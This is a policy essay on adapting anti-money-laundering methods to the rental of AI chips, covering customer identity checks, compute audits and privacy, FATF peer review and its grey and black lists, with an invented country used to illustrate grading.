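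The US procedure under section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act may be easier to copy. FinCEN can send banks the names of suspected terrorists or money launderers, and the banks have two weeks to search their recent records for them. After an attack, investigators could similarly ask every compute provider whether a suspect had rented chips. This would work even if no one had recognised the customer as dangerous beforehand, as long as the providers had recorded real names.

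### Split orders, audits and shared records

After the refusal, Quillmere's owner could set up new companies and order 99 chips from each of five other providers, just under the 100-chip threshold. Banks have long faced the same trick, called structuring, and US law makes it a crime in itself.

Splitting the work between providers slows the customer down if the job is to train one model. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, and the connections between different companies' data centres are too slow for this to work well. Heim and colleagues therefore expect an evader to train part of a model with one provider, copy it to the next and continue there. Since only 99 chips would be working at a time, three months of work on 500 chips would take about 15 months. Jobs made of independent parts, such as answering many separate questions, can run at all five providers at once and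 lose no time.

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much compute each provider supplies to each customer. The provider would calculate each customer's total operations from its own records of chip assignments and billing, allowing for the share of peak speed actually used. For example, 99 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^23 operations. The provider would also compare the sum of all its customers' jobs with the chip-hours it billed, to detect unrecorded use. It would report the totals twice a year to the government or an accredited auditor. Other auditors would examine whether providers had checked their customers properly and look for what US export regulators call self-blinding, such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning what they intend to do.

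An audit of this kind can reveal a provider that hides a customer or ignores a limit, but it can't reveal Quillmere's owner, because each of the five providers would truthfully report a small customer with a different name. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective and say a skilled evader could get around it.

Auditors can also be deceived about basic facts. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and setting up dummy servers with false serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. According to the indictment, one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A cloud firm could falsify its usage records more easily than build dummy servers, but an auditor could check those records against the electricity bill, which the firm doesn't write.

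To catch customers who split an order among several providers, the providers would have to compare customer records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest Section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act as a model. It lets US financial firms that have notified FinCEN voluntarily share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Compute providers have no such protection, and competitors who exchange lists of customers may break competition law. Egan and Heim think Congress or the competition authorities could settle this, since the authorities had already said that companies could share information about cyber threats under a well-designed scheme.

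Providers could also compare customers without showing one another their lists. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists have in common. In one simple version, provider A turns every passport number x on its list into a scrambled number H(x) and raises it to a secret power a. Provider B does the same to its own list with a secret power b. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which the secret powers are very hard to recover. The order of the powers doesn't matter:

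(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a

A passport number on both lists therefore produces the same final number, and neither provider can read the entries that don't match. The two can then add up the shared customer's chips. Both providers have to record the same identifier for the same person, so the method would link Quillmere's orders only if they had found the true owner. Five friends with five passports would still look like five customers. The method also offers little privacy if a provider can add invented entries to its list to test whether a particular person is a rival's customer, so someone would have to audit the lists.

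### Privacy and trade secrets

Opponents object that these checks collect sensitive information about many harmless people. Goemans and colleagues note that a US technology think tank has judged customer checks by cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme covers a few large companies, and that European data law protects people more strictly than companies. The reply is fair for customers who train the largest models. But the file on such a company still contains its owners' birth dates and home addresses, and if the checks applied to anyone renting a single chip, most customers would be individuals.

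Stored documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, and blamed a breach at an outside support firm. A provider could reduce this danger by having a specialist check the document and keeping only the name, the document number and the result. Investigators could still trace a customer from those.

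Some of the strongest resistance comes from fear of foreign governments. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, because the agreements didn't protect the data well enough. China's 2017 intelligence law requires its citizens and companies to help the intelligence services when asked. To reduce the conflict between allies, Heim and colleagues propose an arrangement like Allison and Triolo's, except that the cloud companies would do the reporting, always to the customer's own government. China and the United States are unlikely to trust each other enough for such an arrangement, but each could check customers at home and answer specific requests after an attack.

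Companies worry more about what their competitors could learn. The number of chips a company rents, and for how long, can reveal when it will release a new model and how large the model will be. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI companies while developing models of their own, so a cloud firm may already know this about a rival. Customer checks would add little to that knowledge unless the provider demanded details of the training data or the design. A duty to share records would spread it to other providers. That is a reason to share only the identities of customers who appear on several lists, and to send the amounts they rent to a public body instead of to other providers.

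People who are unfairly suspected have few ways to defend themselves. Pavlidis and colleagues describe how banks increasingly use AI systems to judge customers by patterns across many accounts and countries, rather than by a particular payment that a customer could explain. Staff review the alerts but may not understand how the system reached them, and the ban on warning customers keeps the reasons secret. Compute providers would probably buy similar software, but the secrecy could be narrower for them. A government could limit it to reports already sent to the authorities and require a provider to explain any refusal that rests on missing documents, as Quillmere's did, so that an honest customer could supply them.

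## Peer review among states

A government that makes its own compute providers check their customers gains little if an attacker can rent the same chips from a careless provider abroad. So each government has an interest in knowing whether the others enforce their rules. In finance, governments find out through mutual evaluation, the FATF's system of peer review.

### From questionnaire to published grades

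An evaluation takes about a year and a half under the procedures that the FATF (2022) wrote for its current round and has since amended. The country and the FATF's secretariat agree on the dates at least 18 months before the plenary that will debate the report. The country bears the burden of proving that it meets the standards.

Seven months before the assessors visit, the country under review sends in a questionnaire on the laws it has changed since its last evaluation. About three months later, it sends an account of its results, with figures and cases. Meanwhile, other governments tell the assessors how readily the country has answered their requests for help. Assessors count only laws that take effect by the end of the visit, not bills still before parliament.

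The team has five or six officials, mostly from FATF member countries, including at least one expert each in law, finance and policing. They have to pass a training course, sign a confidentiality agreement and disclose conflicts of interest. Three reviewers from other countries read the drafts and look for inconsistencies with earlier reports but can't change anything.

The visit lasts 13 to 16 working days, nine or ten of them filled with meetings. The country provides an office and has to keep listening devices out of the meetings. Assessors may ask for documents, which the country can redact. They may also meet private firms without a government official present if they think one would inhibit people. During the US visit in March 2026, a lawyer for a national association of trust and estate lawyers met the assessors at the Treasury to discuss who owns trusts, according to Wiggin's *FATF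 Task Force Engages with Treasury on U.S. Mutual Evaluation Review* (2026).

The assessors then give two sets of grades. One covers the forty recommendations and measures whether the right laws and institutions exist. The other covers eleven outcomes and measures whether those laws and institutions work. For example, recommendation 24 concerns rules on company ownership, while outcome 5 concerns whether investigators can quickly find out who owns a company. The Isle of Man GSC's *Financial Action Task Force Immediate Outcomes explained*, a guide from the island's gambling regulator, defines the grades as follows.

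| Grade for laws | Shortcomings | Grade for results | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | Minor |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | Moderate |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Fundamental |

At least 27 weeks pass between the end of the visit and the plenary. During that time, the country comments on two drafts and meets the assessors to discuss the remaining disagreements. Six weeks before the plenary, the draft goes to all members, who pick out about five disputed points. The plenary debates these for three or four hours. It can change the text only by consensus, so a country that dislikes a grade has to convince either the assessors beforehand or nearly everyone at the plenary. The adopted report belongs to the FATF as a whole, which publishes it after one more check for consistency. For example,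 members adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, and the FATF (2026) planned to publish them in September or October.

Each country also receives a list of the most important changes it needs to make, with deadlines, and the FATF's president sends a copy to the responsible minister. Countries with modest shortcomings report back occasionally, while those with larger ones enter enhanced follow-up and report more often. The FATF refers the worst cases to the group that prepares its public lists.

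### The same method for 200 jurisdictions

The FATF evaluates only its own members. Nine regional bodies, with between 7 and 41 members each, evaluate everyone else. The FATF expects them to use procedures that are the same as or similar to its own, which it sets out in its *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*. One joint team can evaluate a country that belongs to both the FATF and a regional body, as when the FATF and its Asia-Pacific counterpart examined Singapore.

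The IMF and the World Bank also lead some evaluations. The IMF led Austria's evaluation, which the FATF (2026) adopted in February. Both institutions include the findings in their general reviews of a country's financial system, which gives finance ministers who don't attend FATF meetings a reason to read them.

The FATF (2022) tightened the procedure for the round that began in 2024. A round now lasts six years, whereas the previous one ran from 2013 to 2024. After the evaluation, a country has three years to fix its main faults. If it fails, it automatically faces measures that can include a public statement of concern. In grading results, the FATF now assesses banks separately from businesses outside finance, both on how well they carry out their duties and on how well officials supervise them, so good results for banks can't offset poor results for lawyers.

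The shorter cycle means more work for countries with few experts. AML Intelligence warned that such countries could get stuck in continuous reporting, because the officials who write the reports are often the ones who should be fixing the problems. The regional bodies also have to find more assessors in less time.

### Countries pass laws faster than they get results

In April 2022 the FATF (2022) published a review of 120 evaluations that it and the regional bodies had carried out since 2013. Countries had done much better on laws than on results.

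| Measure | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Had satisfactory laws overall in 2012 | 36% |
| Had satisfactory laws overall in 2022 | 76% |
| Had adequate laws on company ownership | 52% |
| Achieved transparent company ownership in practice | 9% |
| Supervised banks and other firms effectively | 10% |
| Had firms that prevented money laundering and terrorist financing effectively | 3% |

The FATF complained that many governments took a "tick box" approach to passing laws. The last row of the table matters most for compute because it measures whether private firms check their customers, keep records and report suspicions. About four of 120 countries did well on this measure.

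The FATF's way of counting exaggerates the gap, though the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. The FATF updated the grades for laws whenever a country had improved them since its evaluation, but left the grades for results as they stood at the time of the visit, which for some countries was years earlier. This gave governments an incentive to pass laws between evaluations, since better enforcement couldn't raise their grades until the next visit. The new list of repairs should help, because it includes actions to improve results.

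Wealth and experience also seem to matter. More than 80 per cent of FATF members scored well on understanding and responding to their own risks, compared with 19 per cent of countries that belonged only to a regional body. But the members also had legal gaps, which their ministers pledged to close that same month, "desirous of leading by example", in the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022).

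### The American register of owners

In 2016 the FATF graded the United States non-compliant on company ownership, and gave it the lowest grade for results in that area, because American states formed companies without asking who owned them. In January 2021 Congress required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, citing compliance with international standards among its reasons. FinCEN opened a register of these reports in January 2024. Two months later the FATF raised the grade by two steps, to largely compliant (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). By then, 32 of the country's 40 grades were in the upper half of the scale. The three remaining non-compliant grades concerned lawyers, accountants and other businesses outside finance.

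In October 2024 the U.S. Treasury Department said in *FATF Completes Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations* (2024) that it was pursuing further reforms before the next evaluation. Five months later, under a new president, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the register. By September 2026 it had abolished the rule for those companies, according to WBUR's *Did the Treasury just make it easier to launder money?* (2026).

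Assessors from the FATF and its Asia-Pacific and Caribbean counterparts visited the United States in March 2026, and the FATF (2026) has now published their joint report. The United States again received a low grade for ownership transparency and entered enhanced follow-up, as Pycraft (2026) noted in *FATF US evaluation 2026*. He added that a separate request concerning federal records would allow the disposal of ownership reports that companies had already filed. According to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026), the FATF found the financial system otherwise mature and highly capable, but faulted company secrecy and the regulation of professionals outside finance. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reported that the FATF judged the country to be falling short overall.

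The United States received the same grade ten years apart, with a real reform in between. Peer review probably helped bring about the reform, and it made the reversal public but didn't prevent it. A compute regime would face the same problem, because the country with the most rented AI chips to supervise is also the one best able to ignore a bad grade.

### Why states comply with a body that can't bind them

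Pursiainen, a lawyer who served on Finland's delegation to the FATF, sorts the scholarly explanations into two camps, one of which stresses coercion. On this account, legislators pass what the assessors recommend because an FATF listing makes foreign banks wary of a country and raises its borrowing costs. Mekpor, Aboagye and Welbeck, who compared countries' compliance statistically, concluded that governments seemed to do just enough to stay off the blacklist. Goldbarsht adds a legal tactic, in which the FATF presents many recommendations as restatements of binding law, such as Security Council resolution 1373, and governments then treat the rest as binding too.

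The other camp stresses persuasion and imitation. Kerwer and Hülsse argue that governments accept the standards because experts write them, since non-members comply even though most formal penalties don't reach them. But the public lists do reach non-members, which weakens this argument. Heng and McDonagh (2008) describe something closer to imitation, in which governments come to see the standards as the right way of doing things and want to belong to the community that follows them. Nance sees the reviews as a cycle of learning in which countries try out a standard, assessors see what works, and members rewrite the standard. In his view, penalties serve mainly to make countries take part. He also points out that researchers had repeatedly tried to measure the cost of blacklisting and found none.

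Pursiainen tests these theories on the Nordic countries, which usually accept international rules readily. After 2001 the FATF wanted every country to have an administrative procedure for freezing terrorists' assets. The Nordic governments resisted for more than a decade before giving way. They were rich, cooperative members with little reason to fear a blacklist, so repeated criticism from their peers is a more likely cause than market pressure. The US register also gives the persuasion theory some support, since Congress had little to fear from the FATF either. Coercion is a more convincing explanation for poor countries that depend on foreign banks.

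Both cases suggest that peer review alone moves governments slowly, and that governments can change their minds. After an attack, the people running a compute regime would want results within months, and they would need some material pressure to get them from reluctant countries.

### What a compute review would test

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, compare several degrees of monitoring for a proposed AI standards organisation. The least intrusive is self-reporting by countries, as under the Paris climate agreement. The FATF goes further by checking whether governments have adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. The most intrusive option would be inspections of large data centres, modelled on nuclear safeguards. Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring makes consensus harder to reach.

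For customer checks, something close to the FATF's approach should be enough, because assessors can establish whether a provider knows who rented a chip without knowing what the chip is calculating. But the 2022 figures are a reason to give results more weight, relative to laws, than the FATF does. A compute review could manage with a handful of legal standards, covering which businesses must check customers, what they must find out, what records they keep and how the country helps foreign investigators. It should put most of its effort into measuring what providers do.

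Large cloud companies and small providers would need separate grades, as banks and lawyers have in the current FATF round. FATF assessors are supposed to weigh each fault by how much the affected sector matters to the country's economy. This makes sense for money laundering, because a large bank can move far more dirty money than a small exchange office. The same weighting would mislead in a review aimed at terrorists, because an attacker who needs eight chips could get them from one small, careless provider.

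Rental records can reveal a customer's plans, so providers won't want foreign officials browsing their files. Assessors could instead ask the provider to add a random number to every customer file, so that nobody could recover a name by guessing. The provider would then run each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It would give the codes to the assessors, who would choose some at random.

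For each code chosen, the provider would show the file to its national regulator, which would confirm that the file matches the code. The regulator would tell the assessors whether the file contains a verified identity document and an owner's name. The assessors would learn only the rough size of the rental, such as 8 to 100 chips. The sample doesn't have to be large. If 5 per cent of files lack an owner's name, the chance that 60 random files include none of them is:

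(1 − 0.05)^60 ≈ 0.05

A provider could still leave a customer off the list, so the regulator would also have to check the list against total billing and electricity use. The assessors would have to trust the regulator, but some regulators will want to protect their own industry.

Assessors can depend less on the regulator by trying to rent chips themselves. Findley and colleagues tested company formation agents in a similar way by email, and their method would suit compute even better, because providers sell online and deliver at once. At an illustrative 2 dollars per chip-hour, 60 orders of eight chips for one hour would cost about 1,000 dollars. Some test customers would offer no identity document, and others would present a company whose papers don't reveal its owner.

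Assessors could place most of these orders from home, before the visit. But using forged documents is a crime in most countries, so the assessed country's own authorities would have to authorise or place any orders that involve them. Some governments would object to any undercover work by foreign officials, so the rules would need to make consent to it a condition of taking part. Universities could run the simpler tests independently. The FATF's assessors are already allowed to use credible outside sources, and a government would find it hard to suppress a published study.

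Reviewing countries every six years would be too infrequent for AI. If the computation used to train leading models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow 4,096-fold over a six-year round and eightfold during the 18 months that a single evaluation takes. The FATF judges a country by the standards in force when it submits its questionnaire and considers later changes in the follow-up. The same rule would be sensible for a compute review, but only if reviews were more frequent.

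Test purchases every year and a full visit every three years would be realistic for the countries with most of the chips, but not for all countries. Visiting 200 jurisdictions every three years would take about 67 visits a year and, with five assessors each, more than 300 officials. The FATF's plenary normally discusses only two or three reports at a time. Countries with few data centres could do without the full visit, as long as someone regularly tested their providers.

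### Grades for an invented country

Velmark, a fictional country, has three large cloud companies and about 40 small providers and marketplaces. It passed a law on compute customers two years ago. The assessors grade four parts of the law and four results.

| What the assessors examine | What they find | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Law: businesses covered | Anyone renting out AI chips remotely, except marketplaces that only match owners with renters | Partially compliant |
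| Law: identity and ownership checks | Meets the standard, but doesn't require providers to recheck old customers | Largely compliant |
| Law: records | Names, documents and chip-hours kept for five years | Compliant |
| Law: help for foreign investigators | Requires a court order, which takes four months | Partially compliant |
| Result: large companies know their customers | 4 of 180 sampled files lack an owner's name | Substantial |
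| Result: small providers and marketplaces know theirs | 29 of 60 test orders obtained chips without any identity document | Low |
| Result: the regulator corrects failures | Five inspectors, 12 visits in two years, no fines | Moderate |
| Result: investigators can trace a past rental | The regulator names the customer within two weeks in 13 of 20 cases | Moderate |

The first draft counted 33 successful test orders. Velmark's officials showed that in four of these the provider had demanded a passport and cut off the customer within the hour, so the assessors reduced the figure to 29. Velmark then asked for a moderate grade, since about half the orders had failed. The assessors refused. An attacker who tried Velmark's small providers at random would need about two attempts to succeed, so the checks did little to stop one.

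The government also pointed out that its three large companies own 95 per cent of the country's AI chips and had done well. That is a fair argument about supervising the training of the most advanced models, and it would persuade some delegations in the plenary, but it has little bearing on a small group with a published model. Velmark's list of fixes therefore starts with extending the law to all marketplaces, and the assessors repeat the test orders after a year.

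### Who would do the reviewing

A team reviewing states' compute rules would need a different mix of people from the FATF's lawyers, financial regulators and police. It would include a lawyer, a police investigator who has traced online accounts, an export-control official who knows how buyers hide who owns them, and someone who can read a cloud company's billing and usage records. Governments employ few people who can read such records.

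National AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models, could supply some of them. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar compares these institutes with financial intelligence units. He argues that technical cooperation between the units gave the FATF's recommendations their force, and that the institutes could do the same for AI principles. The comparison is loose because financial intelligence units receive reports about named people, while safety institutes mostly study models and have no experience examining customer files.

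Wagman also proposes independent panels, with members from the public and private sectors, to judge whether companies and states meet agreed criteria. The criteria would describe real-world outcomes, because detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. This focus on outcomes fits the FATF's experience, and test purchases would be one way to check them. Putting company staff on the panels is riskier. An engineer from Amazon or Alibaba understands usage records better than most officials but works for a competitor of the firms under review. Companies could help design the tests and interpret anonymous results without seeing any customer's file.

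### From the G7 to forty members

The FATF expanded from 16 members in 1989 to 28 within three years, mostly by admitting other rich countries. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico joined in 2000, Russia and South Africa in 2003, India in 2010 and Saudi Arabia in 2019. It now has 40 members: 38 countries and territories, including Hong Kong, and two regional organisations. Candidates must undergo an evaluation before joining, so new members accept peer review as well as the rules.

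China moved towards FATF membership in stages. It helped Russia found a regional body for Eurasia in 2004, became an FATF observer in 2005, received assessors in 2006 and joined in June 2007, 18 years after the FATF was founded. By then it was a large trading country whose banks wanted to expand abroad. It accepted standards that other countries had written, although it has since had a say in revising them.

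The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Russia can no longer take part in FATF meetings as a member, but it must still meet the standards and remains active in the Eurasian body. The suspension let evaluations continue without requiring Russia's neighbours to choose sides.

Shankar sees the FATF's expansion as a template for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in May 2023 and which produced principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI that October. China is not part of the process. He thinks it could expand as the FATF did, with regional bodies adapting the standards to local conditions. He also concedes that critics consider the FATF slow and overburdened with requirements, and that its enforcement methods don't transfer easily. Before limiting a country's access to AI systems or cloud computing, the G7 would have to agree on AI policy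 and data protection, which it has not done.

Ho and colleagues are more doubtful about starting with a small group. A club of like-minded countries can decide quickly when a risk is urgent, but it may have more trouble enlisting others later. China did join the FATF, but it took 18 years, which is far too long for a rule about chips. To attract participants, Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to advanced AI or computing resources, and restricting AI imports from countries that fail certification.

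### Would the United States and China review each other?

The United States and China already take part in reviewing each other's controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. Both have seats in the plenary of the Financial Action Task Force, which debates and adopts the report on each country, and both belong to the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, which took part in the 2026 evaluation of the United States. The IMF, rather than a team of officials from other members, led China's last evaluation in 2018, so the lead assessor was somewhat removed from disputes between the two governments.

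Peer review of compute providers would be much harder. American officials would not want Chinese assessors to see the records of companies that rent chips to the US government or to AI developers, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about American assessors. Chinese officials would also worry that a review that counted chips could give American prosecutors evidence, since many of the restricted AI chips in Chinese data centres probably arrived in breach of US export rules. Ho and colleagues thought that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult, though they considered the safety of advanced systems a possible shared interest. They suggested that automated monitoring might allow closer inspection without exposing secrets.

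A narrow review has a better chance of including both the United States and China. Assessors from third countries could examine both, with American and Chinese officials commenting on the drafts and voting in the plenary. The standards could cover only who rents chips and leave out where the chips came from. Washington would dislike that concession, because it would mean certifying the customer checks of data centres that it believes are using smuggled hardware, but without it Beijing would have strong reason to stay away.

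Wagman thinks an understanding between the two countries is essential but not enough, and wants a broader coalition to keep up the pressure, such as the G20, a group of large economies that includes both. She argues that no government can restrain its own companies unless China has made a comparable commitment. That argument is strongest for limits on developing powerful models, where a country that holds back can lose its lead. An identity check loses a provider some customers and takes some staff time, so either country could introduce one without waiting for the other.

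China might get a better grade than the United States at first, because its laws already require cloud customers to give their real identity, while no federal law makes an American provider verify an American customer. China could present a good grade as proof that it takes the danger seriously. The United States would have to fill the gap in its law before the assessors arrived, or accept a poor grade in a review it had probably helped design.

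## Listing countries that fall short

Velmark's government could accept its poor grades, promise improvements and do nothing. In finance, the FATF tries to discourage this by publishing the names of the countries that did worst. It doesn't ask for penalties against most of them, relying instead on foreign banks to become wary of those countries' customers and on governments to fear that reaction.

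### The list of 2000 to 2006

In June 2000 the FATF named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Nauru, the Philippines and Russia. It had judged them against 25 criteria, such as excessive bank secrecy and obstacles to finding out who owns a company. It named eight more the following year. If a country didn't improve, the FATF asked its members to take countermeasures, which could range from stricter identity checks to limits on transactions. It called for countermeasures against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar.

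Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 inhabitants, had licensed some 400 banks, most of which existed only on paper. The FATF called for countermeasures in December 2001, and a year later the US Treasury designated Nauru under section 311 of the PATRIOT Act. Nauru abolished the paper banks and left the FATF's list in 2005. Because the two measures overlapped, it is hard to tell how much the list achieved by itself. Myanmar was the last country to leave the list, in October 2006.

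Critics said the list coerced outsiders. The FATF applied its criteria only to non-members, which had taken no part in writing them, although some members, including the United States, had the same faults. The IMF and the World Bank, to which most of the named countries belonged, considered the procedure incompatible with their own cooperative reviews. In 2002 they agreed to try out assessments based on the FATF's standards, provided the FATF did not start another round of listing during the trial. The FATF never added another country to that list. Russia, which left the list in October 2002, became an FATF member eight months later.

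### Today's grey and black lists

After the financial crisis, the G20 governments asked the FATF to resume putting pressure on countries with weak controls, and in February 2010 it began to publish the two lists it uses now. Members can be listed too. Turkey, a member since 1991, was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024, and South Africa from 2023 to 2025.

A country on the grey list has promised to fix specific faults by agreed dates. The black list is for countries with serious faults that have not made enough progress. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries on the grey list in June 2026. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs told the businesses it supervises that Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq had just joined and that Algeria and Namibia had left. On 30 October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo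 and Monaco. The US Treasury's notice to banks, carried in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), reported no additions, so 18 countries remain on the list.

| List | Countries after 30 October 2026 | What the FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Iran, North Korea | Countermeasures |
| Black | Myanmar | Enhanced checks on customers and transactions, but no countermeasures |
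| Grey | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | No enhanced checks |

### Getting on and getting off

Most countries reach the grey list through a bad mutual evaluation. In the round that ended in 2024, a country qualified for a closer look if, for example, 20 or more of the grades for its laws were in the lower half of the scale, or if at least nine of its eleven grades for results were low or moderate and two or more of those were low. A country could also qualify if it refused an evaluation, or if an FATF member or regional body nominated it. It then normally had a year to fix the problems before the FATF decided whether to list it.

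In October 2024 the FATF changed its priorities for the new round of reviews to focus on its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than 10 billion dollars in financial assets. It reviews the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and first gives them up to two years to improve.

Before listing a country, the FATF negotiates an action plan with its government, which has to commit to the plan at a high political level. The plan sets deadlines for separate tasks, such as prosecuting more launderers or giving investigators access to ownership records. The country reports on its progress up to three times a year. Once it has largely completed every task, assessors visit to check that the reforms are working and that the government means to keep them. The plenary then decides whether to remove the country from the list.

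Monaco's case took nearly four years from evaluation to removal from the grey list. The evaluation came out in January 2023, and the FATF listed Monaco in June 2024. *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) reported that the FATF gave the reforms preliminary approval two years after the listing, but Monaco still had to pass the on-site visit. *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (NEWS.MC, 2026) reported that the decision was still pending in mid-October. The FATF removed Monaco from the list two weeks later.

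The FATF can move a country that misses its deadlines to the black list. It did this to Myanmar in October 2022, after Myanmar failed to finish a plan it had agreed to in 2020. When the FATF took the four countries off the grey list in October 2026, it also warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

### Why banks act on a list that binds nobody

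The grey list creates no legal duty for banks, and the FATF doesn't ask them to apply enhanced checks to the countries on it. National regulators still expect banks to take it into account. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas, for instance, told the firms it supervises to include the June 2026 list in their risk assessments, while noting that the FATF had not called for enhanced checks. The EU goes further by keeping its own list of high-risk countries, based largely on the FATF's, and requiring European banks to apply enhanced checks to business involving those countries.

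Many banks and payment firms rate countries by risk in their software and update the ratings when the FATF publishes its lists (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). A lower rating can delay payments for inspection, reduce credit limits or lead a bank to close its correspondent accounts with banks in the country. A bank doesn't need to believe that a particular customer is a criminal to take these steps, because it is weighing a small profit against the risk of a large fine.

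The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process unofficial market enforcement. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden 2022), a review of her book, describes how it reaches governments. Local banks suffer first, because foreign banks question their payments, and the local banks then press their own government to pass the missing laws. Morse traced such pressure in Thailand and the Philippines. A listed government also has nobody to bargain with over the harm, since the FATF can truthfully answer that banks made their own decisions.

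### What listing changes

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime, and that international banks moved money away from listed countries. The finding on laws is plausible, but it partly reflects the listing procedure, because the FATF lists countries partly for lacking such laws and a country without one usually has to pass it to get off the list. A new law also does not show that a country stops terrorists' money. Zerden notes that Morse did not examine whether listing reduces money laundering or terrorist financing, and that she called for research on it.

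Estimates of the financial cost vary widely. The largest comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). After dropping incomplete records, Kida and Paetzold compared 81 emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list, using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. Capital flows also depend on US interest rates, commodity prices, credit ratings and many other things. Including combinations of these, Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression.

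They therefore used lasso, a method that chooses variables automatically. It looks for the coefficients that make this sum as small as possible:

average of (actual − predicted)² + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients

The first part measures how badly the model fits the data. The second penalizes every variable the model uses, so variables that add little get a coefficient of zero and drop out. The larger λ is, the fewer variables remain. Kida and Paetzold ran the method once to find variables that predict capital inflows and once to find variables that predict listing. They then put the listing and every variable selected in either run into an ordinary regression.

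"The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows", a 2021 IMF working paper, estimates that capital inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of GDP around the time of listing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. Foreign direct investment fell by 3 per cent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent, and other flows, such as bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6 per cent. In a country that produces 40 billion dollars a year, or 10 billion a quarter, the 7.6 per cent fall would be 760 million dollars a quarter. One in four of the emerging and developing countries in the paper's data had a larger quarterly fall during the 2008 financial crisis.

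That is a very large effect for a list that doesn't order anyone to do anything, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Only 0.7 per cent of the observations came from periods when a country was listed. The estimate fell to 4.8 per cent when the analysis covered just one quarter on either side of the announcement. Domestic investors also began moving money abroad a few quarters before the announcement. They may have expected the listing, but a crisis at home could have caused both the capital flight and the bad evaluation. Rebalancing the sample to give listed countries more weight still produced estimates between 6.3 and 7.5 per cent.

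Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect with more data. Using data from 2000 to 2024 on 86 countries, 45 of which had been listed, they estimated that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or 130 to 260 million dollars a quarter for the country in the example. They also compared flows immediately before and after the list's publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This comparison should separate the effect of the list from the effect of the bad evaluation, which banks already knew about. But the data are quarterly, so "immediately after" can mean three months later, by which time much else may have changed. After a country left the list, it regained only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen correspondent accounts they have closed.

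The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries that trade heavily and have few limits on foreign capital. The figures exclude any money that moved to informal brokers or cryptocurrency, which are harder to police, so they may overstate the economic loss.

Other researchers found little or no effect. Kida and Paetzold review several earlier papers, including one by Kudrle that found no systematic effect across 38 tax havens. Another, by Farias and de Almeida, found that foreign direct investment in 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of GDP. A study of payment messages sent between 2004 and 2014 on SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but sent as many as before.

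Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned the whole market explanation. In the final version of their analysis, published in 2024, they reworked Morse's estimate that listing cut foreign banks' lending by about 15 per cent. Gaps in the economic data had reduced her sample to 10 of the 47 listed countries. When they used all 47, along with 88 never-listed countries, the estimated fall was less than 3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no reliable fall in portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Including all the countries required either leaving out the economic controls or filling the gaps with estimated values, which is a weakness, but both methods gave the same result.

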